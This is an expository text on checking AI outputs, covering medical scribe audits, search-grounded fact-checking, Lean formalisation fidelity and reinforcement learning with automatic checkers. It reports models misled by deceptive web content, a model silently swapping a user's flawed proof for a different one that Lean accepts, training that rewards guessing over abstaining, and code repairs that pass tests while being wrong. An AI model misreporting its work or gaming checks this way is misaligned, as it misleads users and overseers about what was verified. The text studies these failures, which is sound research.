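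Some kinds of error leave less room for argument than others. Across the whole audit, the strict panel upheld 32.2% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements and 24.6% of the proposed inventions, but only 4.5% of the alleged cases of a note turning a plan or a possibility into something definite. A reader can check a dose by comparing two numbers, but whether "we'll probably get an ECG" justifies writing "ECG arranged" depends on how firm the reader takes "probably" to be.

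Clinicians' reviews didn't settle where the line should be. A physician on the team, who didn't know which errors the panel had upheld, judged 20 of 21 upheld errors to be genuine, and an independent clinician judged 12 of 12 to be genuine. But they also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be genuine. This suggests either that the clinicians' own standard was closer to the lenient one or that clinicians tend to say yes when asked whether a flagged error is real. The samples are too small to tell which.

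The result also depends on what counts as part of the source. When a patient said that the pain "started yesterday", one product wrote down a calendar date. That date follows from the transcript only if the date of the consultation is known. A scribe in a clinic would have that information, but these products were run on recordings and used the date on which the team played them. The audit counts such dates as failures. Without the invented dates and identities, the share of notes with a failure drops to 24.8%. Neither figure predicts how often a scribe would fail in a clinic that gives it the appointment list and patient records.

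People who compare texts by hand also apply looser rules than they are supposed to. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful, so if each sentence scores 1 or 0, the summary's score is the minimum. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that human labellers behave more as if they took the average, and accept a summary with one unsupported sentence in three as mostly right.

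Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge each sentence in four collections of summaries, where people had already labeled each summary as a whole. In two collections, the average sentence score matched the human labels better than the minimum score did for all five models. In the other two, it did so for three of the five. A model's mistake on one sentence affects the minimum more than the average, which could explain this result, so they checked the models' error rates by hand and found them low enough to rule this out.

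They also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had marked at least one sentence as unfaithful. An annotator checked 78 of those sentences against the source and found that 61 were unfaithful. Because five models had already rejected these sentences, the result doesn't give the error rate for human labels in general. It does show that a person's label of "faithful" can mean only that most of the summary is faithful.

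Comparing a note with a transcript can't show whether the patient's account was accurate. In one audited consultation, the patient recalled an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of about 7.7%, but the note recorded 7.0%. The transcript proves that the note is wrong about what the patient said, but only the laboratory result could show whether 7.7% was right. If the patient had misremembered, a faithful note would have recorded the mistake. The audit couldn't measure how often faithful notes repeat patients' mistakes, because it involved no real patients and gave the products no medical records.

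### Whether search removes the distinction

One might reply that a search engine solves this problem for an assistant. If the input doesn't contain a fact, the assistant can fetch a page that does. The page then becomes part of the input, and one can check whether it supports the answer by comparing the two texts. With enough searching, every question about outside facts would become a question about the input.

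For some questions this is correct, because the source itself determines the answer. If the employee asks for the company's limit on client meals, the current policy document settles the question because it sets the limit. Similarly, a shop's website settles what price the shop is advertising.

For most questions, though, fetching a page establishes only what is written on it. Suppose an assistant has to find out whether a supplement lowers blood pressure, and it finds that claim on a page. The page could be identical whether or not the supplement works, so by the same-input test the answer still depends on outside facts. The assistant can look for a second page about the reliability of the first, but then it has to ask whether the second page is reliable. In practice, the checking stops when somebody decides to trust a source. Some facts, such as who was at the dinner, aren't on any page.

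Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, asked search-enabled versions of GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat about 100 claims that fact-checking organisations had already examined, on topics such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. They phrased each claim in six ways, some as if from a user who wanted to check it and some as if from a user who believed it. They then split the answers into single statements and had a model judge whether the cited pages supported each one. They repeated the judgement using only pages from sites with a good reputation.

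At least one cited page supported 84.5% of GPT-5's statements, and a credible one supported 75.5%. On local issues the figures were 82.7% and 63.9%. Perplexity had the highest scores, 86.0% and 81.1%. The gap between the two scores is only a rough measure, because they don't seem to cover exactly the same answers (for Qwen Chat on health, the credible score is higher). Pages with a poor reputation supported only 1.4% of GPT-5's statements, so propaganda probably explains little of the gap, and the rest probably comes from sites with a mixed reputation or no rating.

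Unreliable sources were rare but concentrated in particular topics and answers. The four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, roughly three quarters of them connected to Russian propaganda outlets. Qwen Chat rarely cited an unreliable site, but in the answers where it did, around 60% of the statements relied on such sites.

The ratings came mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. Vykopal and colleagues rated some of the remaining sites by rule, for example by counting government websites as credible. So people had decided which sources to trust before the automatic check began. Not everyone would accept that government websites are credible, particularly about a war in which governments are parties. The ratings also apply to whole sites, and a site with an excellent record can still be wrong about a particular claim.

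Choosing sources is harder when somebody writes pages to mislead the assistant. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, distinguishes this from the better-known attack in which a web page contains hidden instructions. He gives the example of a website that offers airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The page contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for them will find nothing, and the text is the same whether the offer is genuine or a fraud.

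Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 invented cases, including fake charities, financial scams and useless products. Each model acted as a research assistant and decided whether to include a misleading document in a summary for its user. Without help, the models included between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. They included those for fake charities almost every time. He then gave the models a sentence refuting the document, a warning about its source, or both.

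| Model | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

With both kinds of help, the 19 models included between 0% and 31.7%, and Command R+ was the worst. This is a large improvement, but Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations himself and they were always right, so the models didn't have to find them or decide whether to believe them. All 60 documents were also misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Finding good evidence on the open web is harder. Schlichtkrull cites a 2024 competition in which the best automatic fact-checking systems got 60–65% of real claims right. Today's systems may do better, but a stronger model can't find evidence that nobody has published yet. After an earthquake,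 for instance, people want to donate within hours, but it may take days for anyone to expose a fake appeal.

### Independent sources and instruments

A defender of search can concede that fetched pages don't settle whether a claim is true, but still argue that people don't need certainty about a supplement or a charity. If several independent sources agree, a checker can be confident enough to act without a person investigating each time.

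Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a typical site repeats it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. If one site repeats it, the odds that it is true are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If three sites repeat it independently, the odds are 9 × 9 × 9 to 1, or 729 to 1, a probability of more than 99.8%. If two of the sites copied the third, the odds are still 9 to 1.

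The DREAM experiment is a small example of this working, since the search-based score tracked the false claims without a person looking each one up. Schlichtkrull's results also fit, because most models did much better with both a refutation and a source warning than with either alone.

Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they aren't independent, and checking their independence takes information from outside the pages. Three pages that agree look the same whether their writers investigated separately or copied one press release. Schlichtkrull cites earlier work showing that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together, and anyone who wants to deceive an assistant can publish the same story on a hundred sites. A checker that counts pages would then become more confident as the false copies multiplied. It needs some information about who runs the sites and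 where they got the story, which is harder to find than the pages.

Instruments avoid some of these problems because they record an event without anybody having to remember or describe it. In one audited consultation, the patient had taken their own temperature at home. The note listed it among the clinical measurements as 13.7°C, which is far too low for someone able to take their own temperature. A thermometer that sent its readings straight to the medical record would have prevented this mistake. Someone would still have to check that the thermometer was accurate and that the reading belonged to the right patient. But if a technician tests the thermometer once a year and the clinic uses it 2,000 times between tests, one human check supports all of those readings.

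This is a good answer to the practical problem for facts that an instrument can record. An assistant that can read the clinic's thermometer or the bank's payment records can verify many things it used to take on trust, and people can spend their time testing the instruments and choosing the sources. It works less well for facts that leave no reliable trace. In the expense claim, the restaurant's card terminal can confirm that somebody paid $186 that evening, and a calendar invitation the client accepted would make it more likely that the client came, but neither records who sat at the table.

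## A passed check and the claim it was meant to test

Like the card terminal, many checking tools work properly but test only a stand-in for what somebody asserted. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026), a proposal for checking research produced with AI, distinguishes the claim, the artefact and the verdict. The *claim* is what a person asserts, the *artefact* is the formal statement, test or script that a computer runs, and the *verdict* is what the tool reports.

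| Claim | Artefact | Verdict | How the artefact could differ from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem in a paper | A statement and proof in a formal language | "Proof accepted" | It leaves out one of the theorem's conditions |
| "Patients on the drug did better" | A statistical script | p < 0.05 | It excludes patients whom the paper counts |
| "This program sorts any list" | A set of tests | "All tests passed" | No test contains a repeated value |

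A faulty tool may give a wrong verdict about the artefact. Even a correct verdict may not apply to the claim if the artefact means something different. *Fidelity* is whether the artefact and the claim mean the same thing. Eigner and colleagues point out that a well-tested tool gives reliable verdicts about artefacts but doesn't improve fidelity, because it receives only the artefact.

An artefact is statement-faithful if it has the same objects, conditions and conclusion as the claim, including any numbers, and if everything the claim mentions exists. It is argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. A faithful statement is enough for someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, but someone checking their own proof also needs a faithful argument.

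### What a proof assistant checks

People have studied fidelity most closely in mathematics, because the tools there are so good at everything else. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

When Lean reports that a proof has passed, the proof is almost always valid, but there have been exceptions. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success without producing a theorem the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, depended on this bug. Lean's developers fixed it, and the Lean community has since released a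 stricter checker that limits which assumptions and commands a proof may use.

Lean's kernel can't detect that a formal statement differs from what its author meant. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a model has to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean, misreads "odd" as "prime", and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Lean accepts the proof because it is valid.

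Less visible errors come from Lean's conventions, under which a formula can look exactly like the one in a paper but mean something else. Every operation has to return a value, so 2/0 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0.

Bastounis and colleagues also show how a wrong proof can lead to a correct verdict. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a deliberately bad proof, which says that p has the root −1 twice and the root 1 once, so that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that neither factor is negative in this range. Both steps are wrong. Multiplying out (x − 1)(x + 1)² gives x³ + x² − x − 1, which is a different polynomial, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. At x = 0 the bad factorisation gives −1, while p(0) is 1.

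The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1, so the theorem is true.

They gave the bad proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as if it were a user's own, and asked the model to write that argument as a proof that Lean would accept. The model instead wrote a proof with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. The theorem and the Lean proof are correct, but the user's proof is still wrong. A student who took Lean's acceptance as a mark for their homework would not have learned about their mistake. In another test, they supplied a correct proof, and the model returned a shorter one that skipped a step.

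This happens because people usually have the model revise its translation until Lean accepts it. If the original argument is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so the process can only end with a different argument.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that it can. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* (2026), another model then took 17 hours to put the result into Lean. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and the Lean code, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

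Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found places where they differ. One is a lemma about the equation Nφ = F, where F is a known function of two variables and N takes the derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma limits how large φ and its derivatives can be. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. For every m, with constants C and K that depend on m:

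- The paper has ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄.
- The Lean code has ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

The paper's bound is stronger than the Lean bound because it needs information about fewer derivatives of F. The Lean bound follows from the paper's, but not the other way around.

The difference comes from a small choice in the proof. Both versions break F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. A limit on r derivatives of F forces the waves to shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)ʳ. Taking m derivatives of φ uses up m of these powers, and undoing N uses up one more. Starting with m + 4 powers leaves three, and starting with m + 5 leaves four. The sum over all the waves is finite if more than two remain, so either choice works. If the paper's estimate of how many powers undoing N uses up is correct, its bound seems to be right, and the Lean code just proves a weaker one.

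The other mismatch they describe in detail is larger and concerns a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper states this bound using a single measure of the difference between two flows, while the Lean version also involves how steeply that difference varies. The Lean proof takes a different route, avoiding a published theorem that the paper relies on. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

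Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, because its intermediate steps could be wrong even though the theorem is true.

That is sensible, but their abstract goes further, suggesting that the process "may offer no confidence" in the written argument. The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true. If the theorem were false, the paper would certainly contain an error, so the proof should raise a reader's confidence in the paper somewhat, though nobody knows by how much.

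OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy between the formula and the code, according to the German radio report *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* (Deutschlandfunk Nova). The report adds that the discrepancy makes the solution neither right nor wrong, and that the team noticed it only after two weeks of detailed checking.

Mathematicians had already complained about the paper for a different reason. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), they said they believed the proof was technically correct but couldn't learn much from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University. The argument matters more to them than the verdict, because they hope to use its ideas elsewhere.

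It's also unclear whether OpenAI proved the theorem that people wanted. Howlett's *Scientific American* article, *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through "a controversial loophole". Lean can't settle this either, because even a perfectly faithful translation of the theorem would leave open whether the prize was meant for it.

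In October 2026 OpenAI released far more results than anyone could examine in this way. Eigner and colleagues count 719 AI-generated manuscripts in 372 families. About 42% of the main results have Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A reader who only wants to know whether a formalised result is true can skip the proof and compare the main statement with its Lean version, but somebody has to make that comparison for each result.

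### Whether a program can decide fidelity

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem, which they summarise by saying that faithful AI translation into Lean is "harder than any computational problem". The theorem concerns a textbook that defines a number without showing that it exists.

Suppose the textbook's author has a numbered list of polynomials. For polynomial number e, she defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

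pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. She then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1. The algebra is trivial. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then nₑ doesn't exist and the remark isn't about anything.

On their account, a faithful translator must translate the remark if nₑ exists and refuse if it doesn't. It therefore has to determine whether there is some n for which every choice of x₁ to xₖ fails. If k is at least 9, no program can do this correctly for every polynomial on the list, not even one with access to a solution to the halting problem. More complicated definitions of the same kind make the question harder without limit, which is what the slogan refers to.

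The theorem is narrower than the slogan. First, "ambiguity" here means uncertainty about whether a defined number exists, not a word having two meanings. Second, the theorem assumes a translator that always gives a final answer, either a faithful translation or a statement that none is possible. It doesn't rule out a translator that may also reply "I can't tell", and the paper accepts that a trustworthy one would often have to.

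Third, the theorem is about a single method that works for every polynomial, while a reader with a particular text has only one polynomial to deal with, which can be easy, as the paper's own example shows. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n is zero for every n when x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the number in the definition doesn't exist. A Lean translation passes anyway, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1. Anyone who knows this convention can see that the translation is unfaithful.

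As with the halting problem, many cases are easy even though no procedure handles them all. In a hard case, the translator can ask the author for a certificate, meaning a proof that the number she defined exists. If nobody can tell whether it exists, she hasn't proved that it does, and the translator can send the definition back until she has.

The Navier–Stokes mismatches are further evidence that people can check particular translations. Bastounis and colleagues found them by reading the paper and the code. After they told GPT-6 Astra which lemma concerned them, it located the extra derivative in under four minutes, but they still had to confirm the answer by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

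Eigner and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a person must stay involved, and they propose four points at which that person decides. The theorem only weakly supports this conclusion, since nobody has shown that people can decide the hard cases either. Ordinary ambiguity is a better argument for it. If a researcher writes "the largest value is 0.37", she may mean exactly 0.37 or a rounded figure. The sentence alone doesn't determine the right translation, but she can explain in a few words which she meant.

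### How often translations go wrong

Even specialists often get formal statements wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated into Lean the main theorems of 50 papers from that journal, one of the most prestigious in mathematics. They wrote the statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth. Then they had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, look for mistakes.

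The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 Lean statements, or 22%. For another seven papers, they found that the published theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption. Most of these omissions were trivial. In one inequality, for instance, the logarithm on the supposedly larger side becomes zero in a case the authors forgot to exclude, while the other side stays positive.

The team corrected its mistakes before release, and nobody has found more since. The 22% therefore measures what careful human review missed, and is weak evidence about the accuracy of the published collection. Most of the statements were also easy to translate. The team had graded 207 papers from one to five by how difficult it was to state their main theorems in Lean, and 36 of the 50 were in the easiest grade.

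The seven flawed theorems also show that a translation can match an author's words but not her meaning. If a theorem is false as printed, a literal translation of it is false too. The team wrote what it presumed the authors had meant, and asked them when this was unclear.

Browning and colleagues also give figures for FormalConjectures, a public collection of mostly open problems stated in Lean. By 2 October 2026 it contained 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 corrections to faulty translations. That is about one correction for every seven statements, but the share of faulty statements could be higher or lower, because some may have needed several corrections and others may contain unnoticed mistakes.

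Simple programs can find some of these faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used one to check about 10,000 Lean problems, from 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks, for known traps such as a division that might be by zero. It gave 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them it also supplied proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or a set of assumptions that can't all be true. The versions overlap, so these totals may count the same fault several times.

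Translations by AI models are harder to assess because the people who build the models often use another model to judge the translations. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared such a judge with human experts on translations by two models, Herald and Kimina. The automatic judge turns the Lean statement back into English and asks a language model whether the result matches the original problem. The table gives the share of competition problems for which the judge and the experts each accepted a translation.

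| Translator | Attempts per problem | Accepted by the automatic judge | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | Up to 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | Up to 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

Ospanov and colleagues emphasise the rows with 128 attempts, where the judge accepted nearly everything and people accepted far fewer of Herald's translations. But with a single attempt, the judge was stricter than the people. The gap probably reverses because a translator with 128 attempts has 128 chances to have a wrong version accepted. If a judge accepts only 3% of wrong translations, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.97¹²⁸) of accepting at least one of 128 wrong ones. Real mistakes are not independent, so this overstates the effect, but a judge that seems reliable on single answers may be much less reliable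 when a system keeps trying until it passes.

Error messages from Lean have a similar effect. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. They counted a translation as faithful if it *compiled* (Lean accepted it as well formed) and two language models each graded it at least 9 out of 10. When GPT-5.2 had no tools, 54 translations compiled and 45 counted as faithful. When it could read Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and 127 counted as faithful. The messages helped a great deal, but 67 of the 149 additional translations that compiled did not count as faithful.

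One failure concerned a set of matrices closed under multiplication and inverses. The textbook's claim that such a set contains the identity matrix relies on an unstated assumption that its members have inverses. When a matrix has no inverse, Lean defines its inverse as the zero matrix. So the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity.

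Newer models seem to make far fewer such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The judge accepted 83% of the statements from each model and rejected 54 translations that had compiled. A closer review attributed only four of the 54 rejections to translation errors, and the rest to errors by the judge or defects in the textbook statements.

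This is to be expected when a fallible judge grades a good translator. Suppose the judge misjudges 10% of faithful translations and 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it correctly rejects 270 and wrongly rejects 70, so 79% of the translations it rejects are actually unfaithful. If only 10 of the 1,000 are unfaithful, it correctly rejects 9 and wrongly rejects 99, so only 8% of those it rejects are.

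The true error rates of the newer models remain unknown. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and Claude Opus 5.5 did the first stage of the closer review, including the review of its own work. The same review missed about one error in six when the team tried it on translations that people had already labelled.

Agreement between AI systems can be evidence of fidelity, though Eigner and colleagues argue that it never is, because two systems can misread a claim in the same way. The two-model test used by Zhang and colleagues matched the majority of human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly sampled statements, and two AI models found the 11 mistakes in the *Annals* statements that people had missed.

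But AI checks can also fail badly. In 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Mainly other AI systems checked that the translations kept the original meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote a member of the Lean community who examined one of the books. Meta reported in its paper that it had formalised 56% of that book's target statements, but he could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

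### The older argument about computer programs

Computer scientists argued about these gaps long before language models existed. By the 1970s some of them hoped to prove mathematically that programs were correct, instead of only testing them. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, objected that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, teach it, simplify it and use it, not just because a proof exists. This process brings mistakes to light. They argued that nobody would do the same with proofs about programs, because such proofs are long and extremely dull. They also pointed out that people's requirements start out informal and a program is formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other informally.

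*The Limits of Correctness* (Brian Cantwell Smith, 1985) describes a 1960 incident in which an American early-warning station in Greenland reported the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack. A proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the model of the world behind the specification is accurate, and in this case the model had left out the moon. This problem remains even when the artefact matches the claim perfectly, just as a faithful summary of a false source is still false.

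In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof cannot establish that a program will run correctly. In his view, we can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, and only observation can show how it will behave.

Engineers have standard terms for part of this. A proof helps with *verification*, which in their narrow sense means checking whether they built something according to its specification. It doesn't help with *validation*, which means checking whether they built the right thing.

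Fetzer's article drew an angry letter from a group of computer scientists, who said he had misrepresented their field. Defenders of program proofs replied that they had never promised certainty about physical machines. A proof shows that a program meets its specification if the compiler and hardware work as described, and engineers can test those assumptions separately. For Lean, Fetzer's worry is minor in practice, because anybody can recheck a proof on another computer or with a checker that somebody else wrote.

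Later studies support both the defenders and the critics of program proofs, because the bugs they found in proved software lay outside what had been proved. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) fed randomly generated programs to a range of compilers and found hundreds of bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, the wrong results they found came from parts that the proof didn't cover. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, and all came from assumptions that the proofs relied on, including mistakes in specifications.

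Proof assistants have also resolved much of the complaint that nobody will read the proofs. The kernel checks every step, so readers no longer need to follow them all to know that a theorem is true. Anthropic's recent Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, according to Bastounis and colleagues. The theorem itself takes one line to state: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Anyone can compare that line with its Lean version, apart from the few basic definitions it uses.

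Of the 207 *Annals* papers that Browning and colleagues graded, 30 have main theorems that are hard even to state in Lean, because they rely on definitions that would take a major research project to write. Where they could, the team used definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, because other mathematicians had already reviewed them. Mathlib's reviewers still carry on the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, in which mathematicians check each other's work, but they now read definitions more than proofs.

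## What training on checkable tasks does to a model

Checkers decide whether somebody should accept a finished answer, and developers also use them to train models. During training, each verdict changes the model slightly, so a mistake that the checker keeps making can become a pattern in the model's answers.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open language models, gave RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, its name. One round of training has three steps:

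1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, perhaps eight.
2. A checker compares each answer with a key, or runs it through a set of tests, and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. A training program adjusts the model so that accepted answers become more probable and rejected ones less probable.

The size of the adjustment depends on how the other answers in the group did. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, an answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass, those two each score +1.73 and the other six each score −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that such groups are common even when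 the checker is correct.

Over many rounds, the training program tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(p ‖ p₀).

Here x is a problem from the training set, y is an answer the model writes, and r(x, y) is the checker's verdict, 1 or 0. E is the average over problems and answers. p(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y, and p₀(y|x) is the probability before training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from p₀, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) explains that developers commonly add this penalty to stop the model from drifting too far from where it started.

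*Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives the exact solution that an ideal training run would reach:

p\*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by e^(1/β). If β is 0.5, the factor is about 7.4, so a model that used to pass 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4) would pass 65% of the time (odds of 7.4 to 4).

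In this ideal solution, a correct answer that the original model almost never wrote stays rare. Researchers disagree about whether real training has the same limit, and Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) review evidence on both sides in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. When the original model gets as many attempts as the trained one, much of the performance gap often disappears, which suggests that training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. But some models trained for a long time have found solutions that the original model did not find in repeated attempts.

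### Facts the checker can't see

The tasks that supply these rewards include maths problems with answer keys, programs with tests, formal proofs, and instructions such as a required format. Most of them fit Wei's conditions for easy checking well. The checker gives equal rewards to any answers it can't tell apart, even if they differ greatly in other ways.

Suppose a developer trains an expenses assistant with a checker that scores only the approved amount. The answers "approve $186" and "approve $186, since the client attended" both earn 1. By the formula above, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, whether or not a client attended, so it does not teach the model to leave out the remark when it is unsupported.

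A developer could also use the auditors' telephone records to reward correct guesses about attendance, but on a new claim the model would still have only the paperwork. Suppose that 60% of claims with this kind of paperwork were for real client dinners, and that a correct guess gets a reward of 1 and a wrong guess gets 0. A model that always answers "the client attended" gets an average reward of 0.6. One that gives this answer at random 60% of the time, and the opposite answer 40% of the time, gets an average of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Training therefore favours giving the same answer every time, even though it is wrong for 40% of claims. "The receipt doesn't show who attended" is the most useful answer for the finance department, but it gets no reward unless the developer chooses to give it one.

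The same incentive applies to any question the model is unsure about. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, which is more than abstaining earns. If the model abstains seven times and guesses correctly once, GRPO gives the correct guess a score of +2.65 and each abstention −0.38, so abstaining becomes less probable.

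The obvious remedy is to make a wrong answer cost something. If it costs k, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero only when

p > k/(1 + k).

With k = 1, guessing raises the model's expected score when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. With k = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with k = 9 it is 90%. The developer has to choose k by deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and this differs between a trivia question and a drug dose. A penalty also works well only if the model's behaviour reflects how likely it is to be right, because a model that is equally confident about everything can only answer every question or none.

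### More answers and more confidence

Tu and colleagues compared models before and after training on a set of factual questions. They counted the questions with no usable answer and measured accuracy on the questions that all the compared models had attempted. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For example, if a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.3.

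| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Version trained on worked examples | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Version trained by reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

After reinforcement learning, the Qwen model attempted almost every question but was no more accurate on those it had attempted before. This is what the guessing calculation predicts. However, the version trained only to imitate worked examples of reasoning changed just as much, even though its training did not reward lucky guesses. The incentive to guess is therefore not the only cause, and may not be the main one. DeepSeek's model became more willing to answer, more accurate and better calibrated, although its accuracy on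 the newly attempted questions was modest.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found worse calibration in a different setting. They trained one model, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO on maths problems and tested it on one American mathematics competition, the 2024 AIME, with eight attempts at each problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

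They also offer a proof that, unless the objective includes a term that rewards variety, the best solution puts all its probability on a single accepted response. This conclusion is too strong as stated, because a model that spreads its probability over several accepted responses also earns the full reward. But the objective doesn't reward the model for staying uncertain, and the expenses example shows how always giving the most likely answer can earn more reward than varying the answer in line with the evidence.

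Earlier attempts to fix this added a calibration term to the reward, which improved calibration but reduced accuracy. Ma and colleagues instead have the model write its confidence after its answer and reward the two parts separately. The target for the confidence depends partly on how many answers in the group were right, so if two of eight pass, a confidence near 25% scores well. Across five maths tests, calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model, and accuracy matched ordinary GRPO. Training with checkers therefore doesn't seem to make overconfidence unavoidable. The method still depends on knowing which training answers were right, so it can't directly teach a model how confident to be on questions that nobody has checked.

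### When the checker makes mistakes

Everything above assumes the checker's verdicts are correct. Gupta and Joshi collected measurements of how often checkers are wrong, and the type of error depends heavily on what the checker does. Programs that compare a maths answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for instance by treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Four settings of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers written in different ways.

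Tests of computer programs more often accept incorrect code, because they leave cases out. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software problems, each with tests that a correct repair should pass. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of the problems sampled, a program searching for loopholes found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

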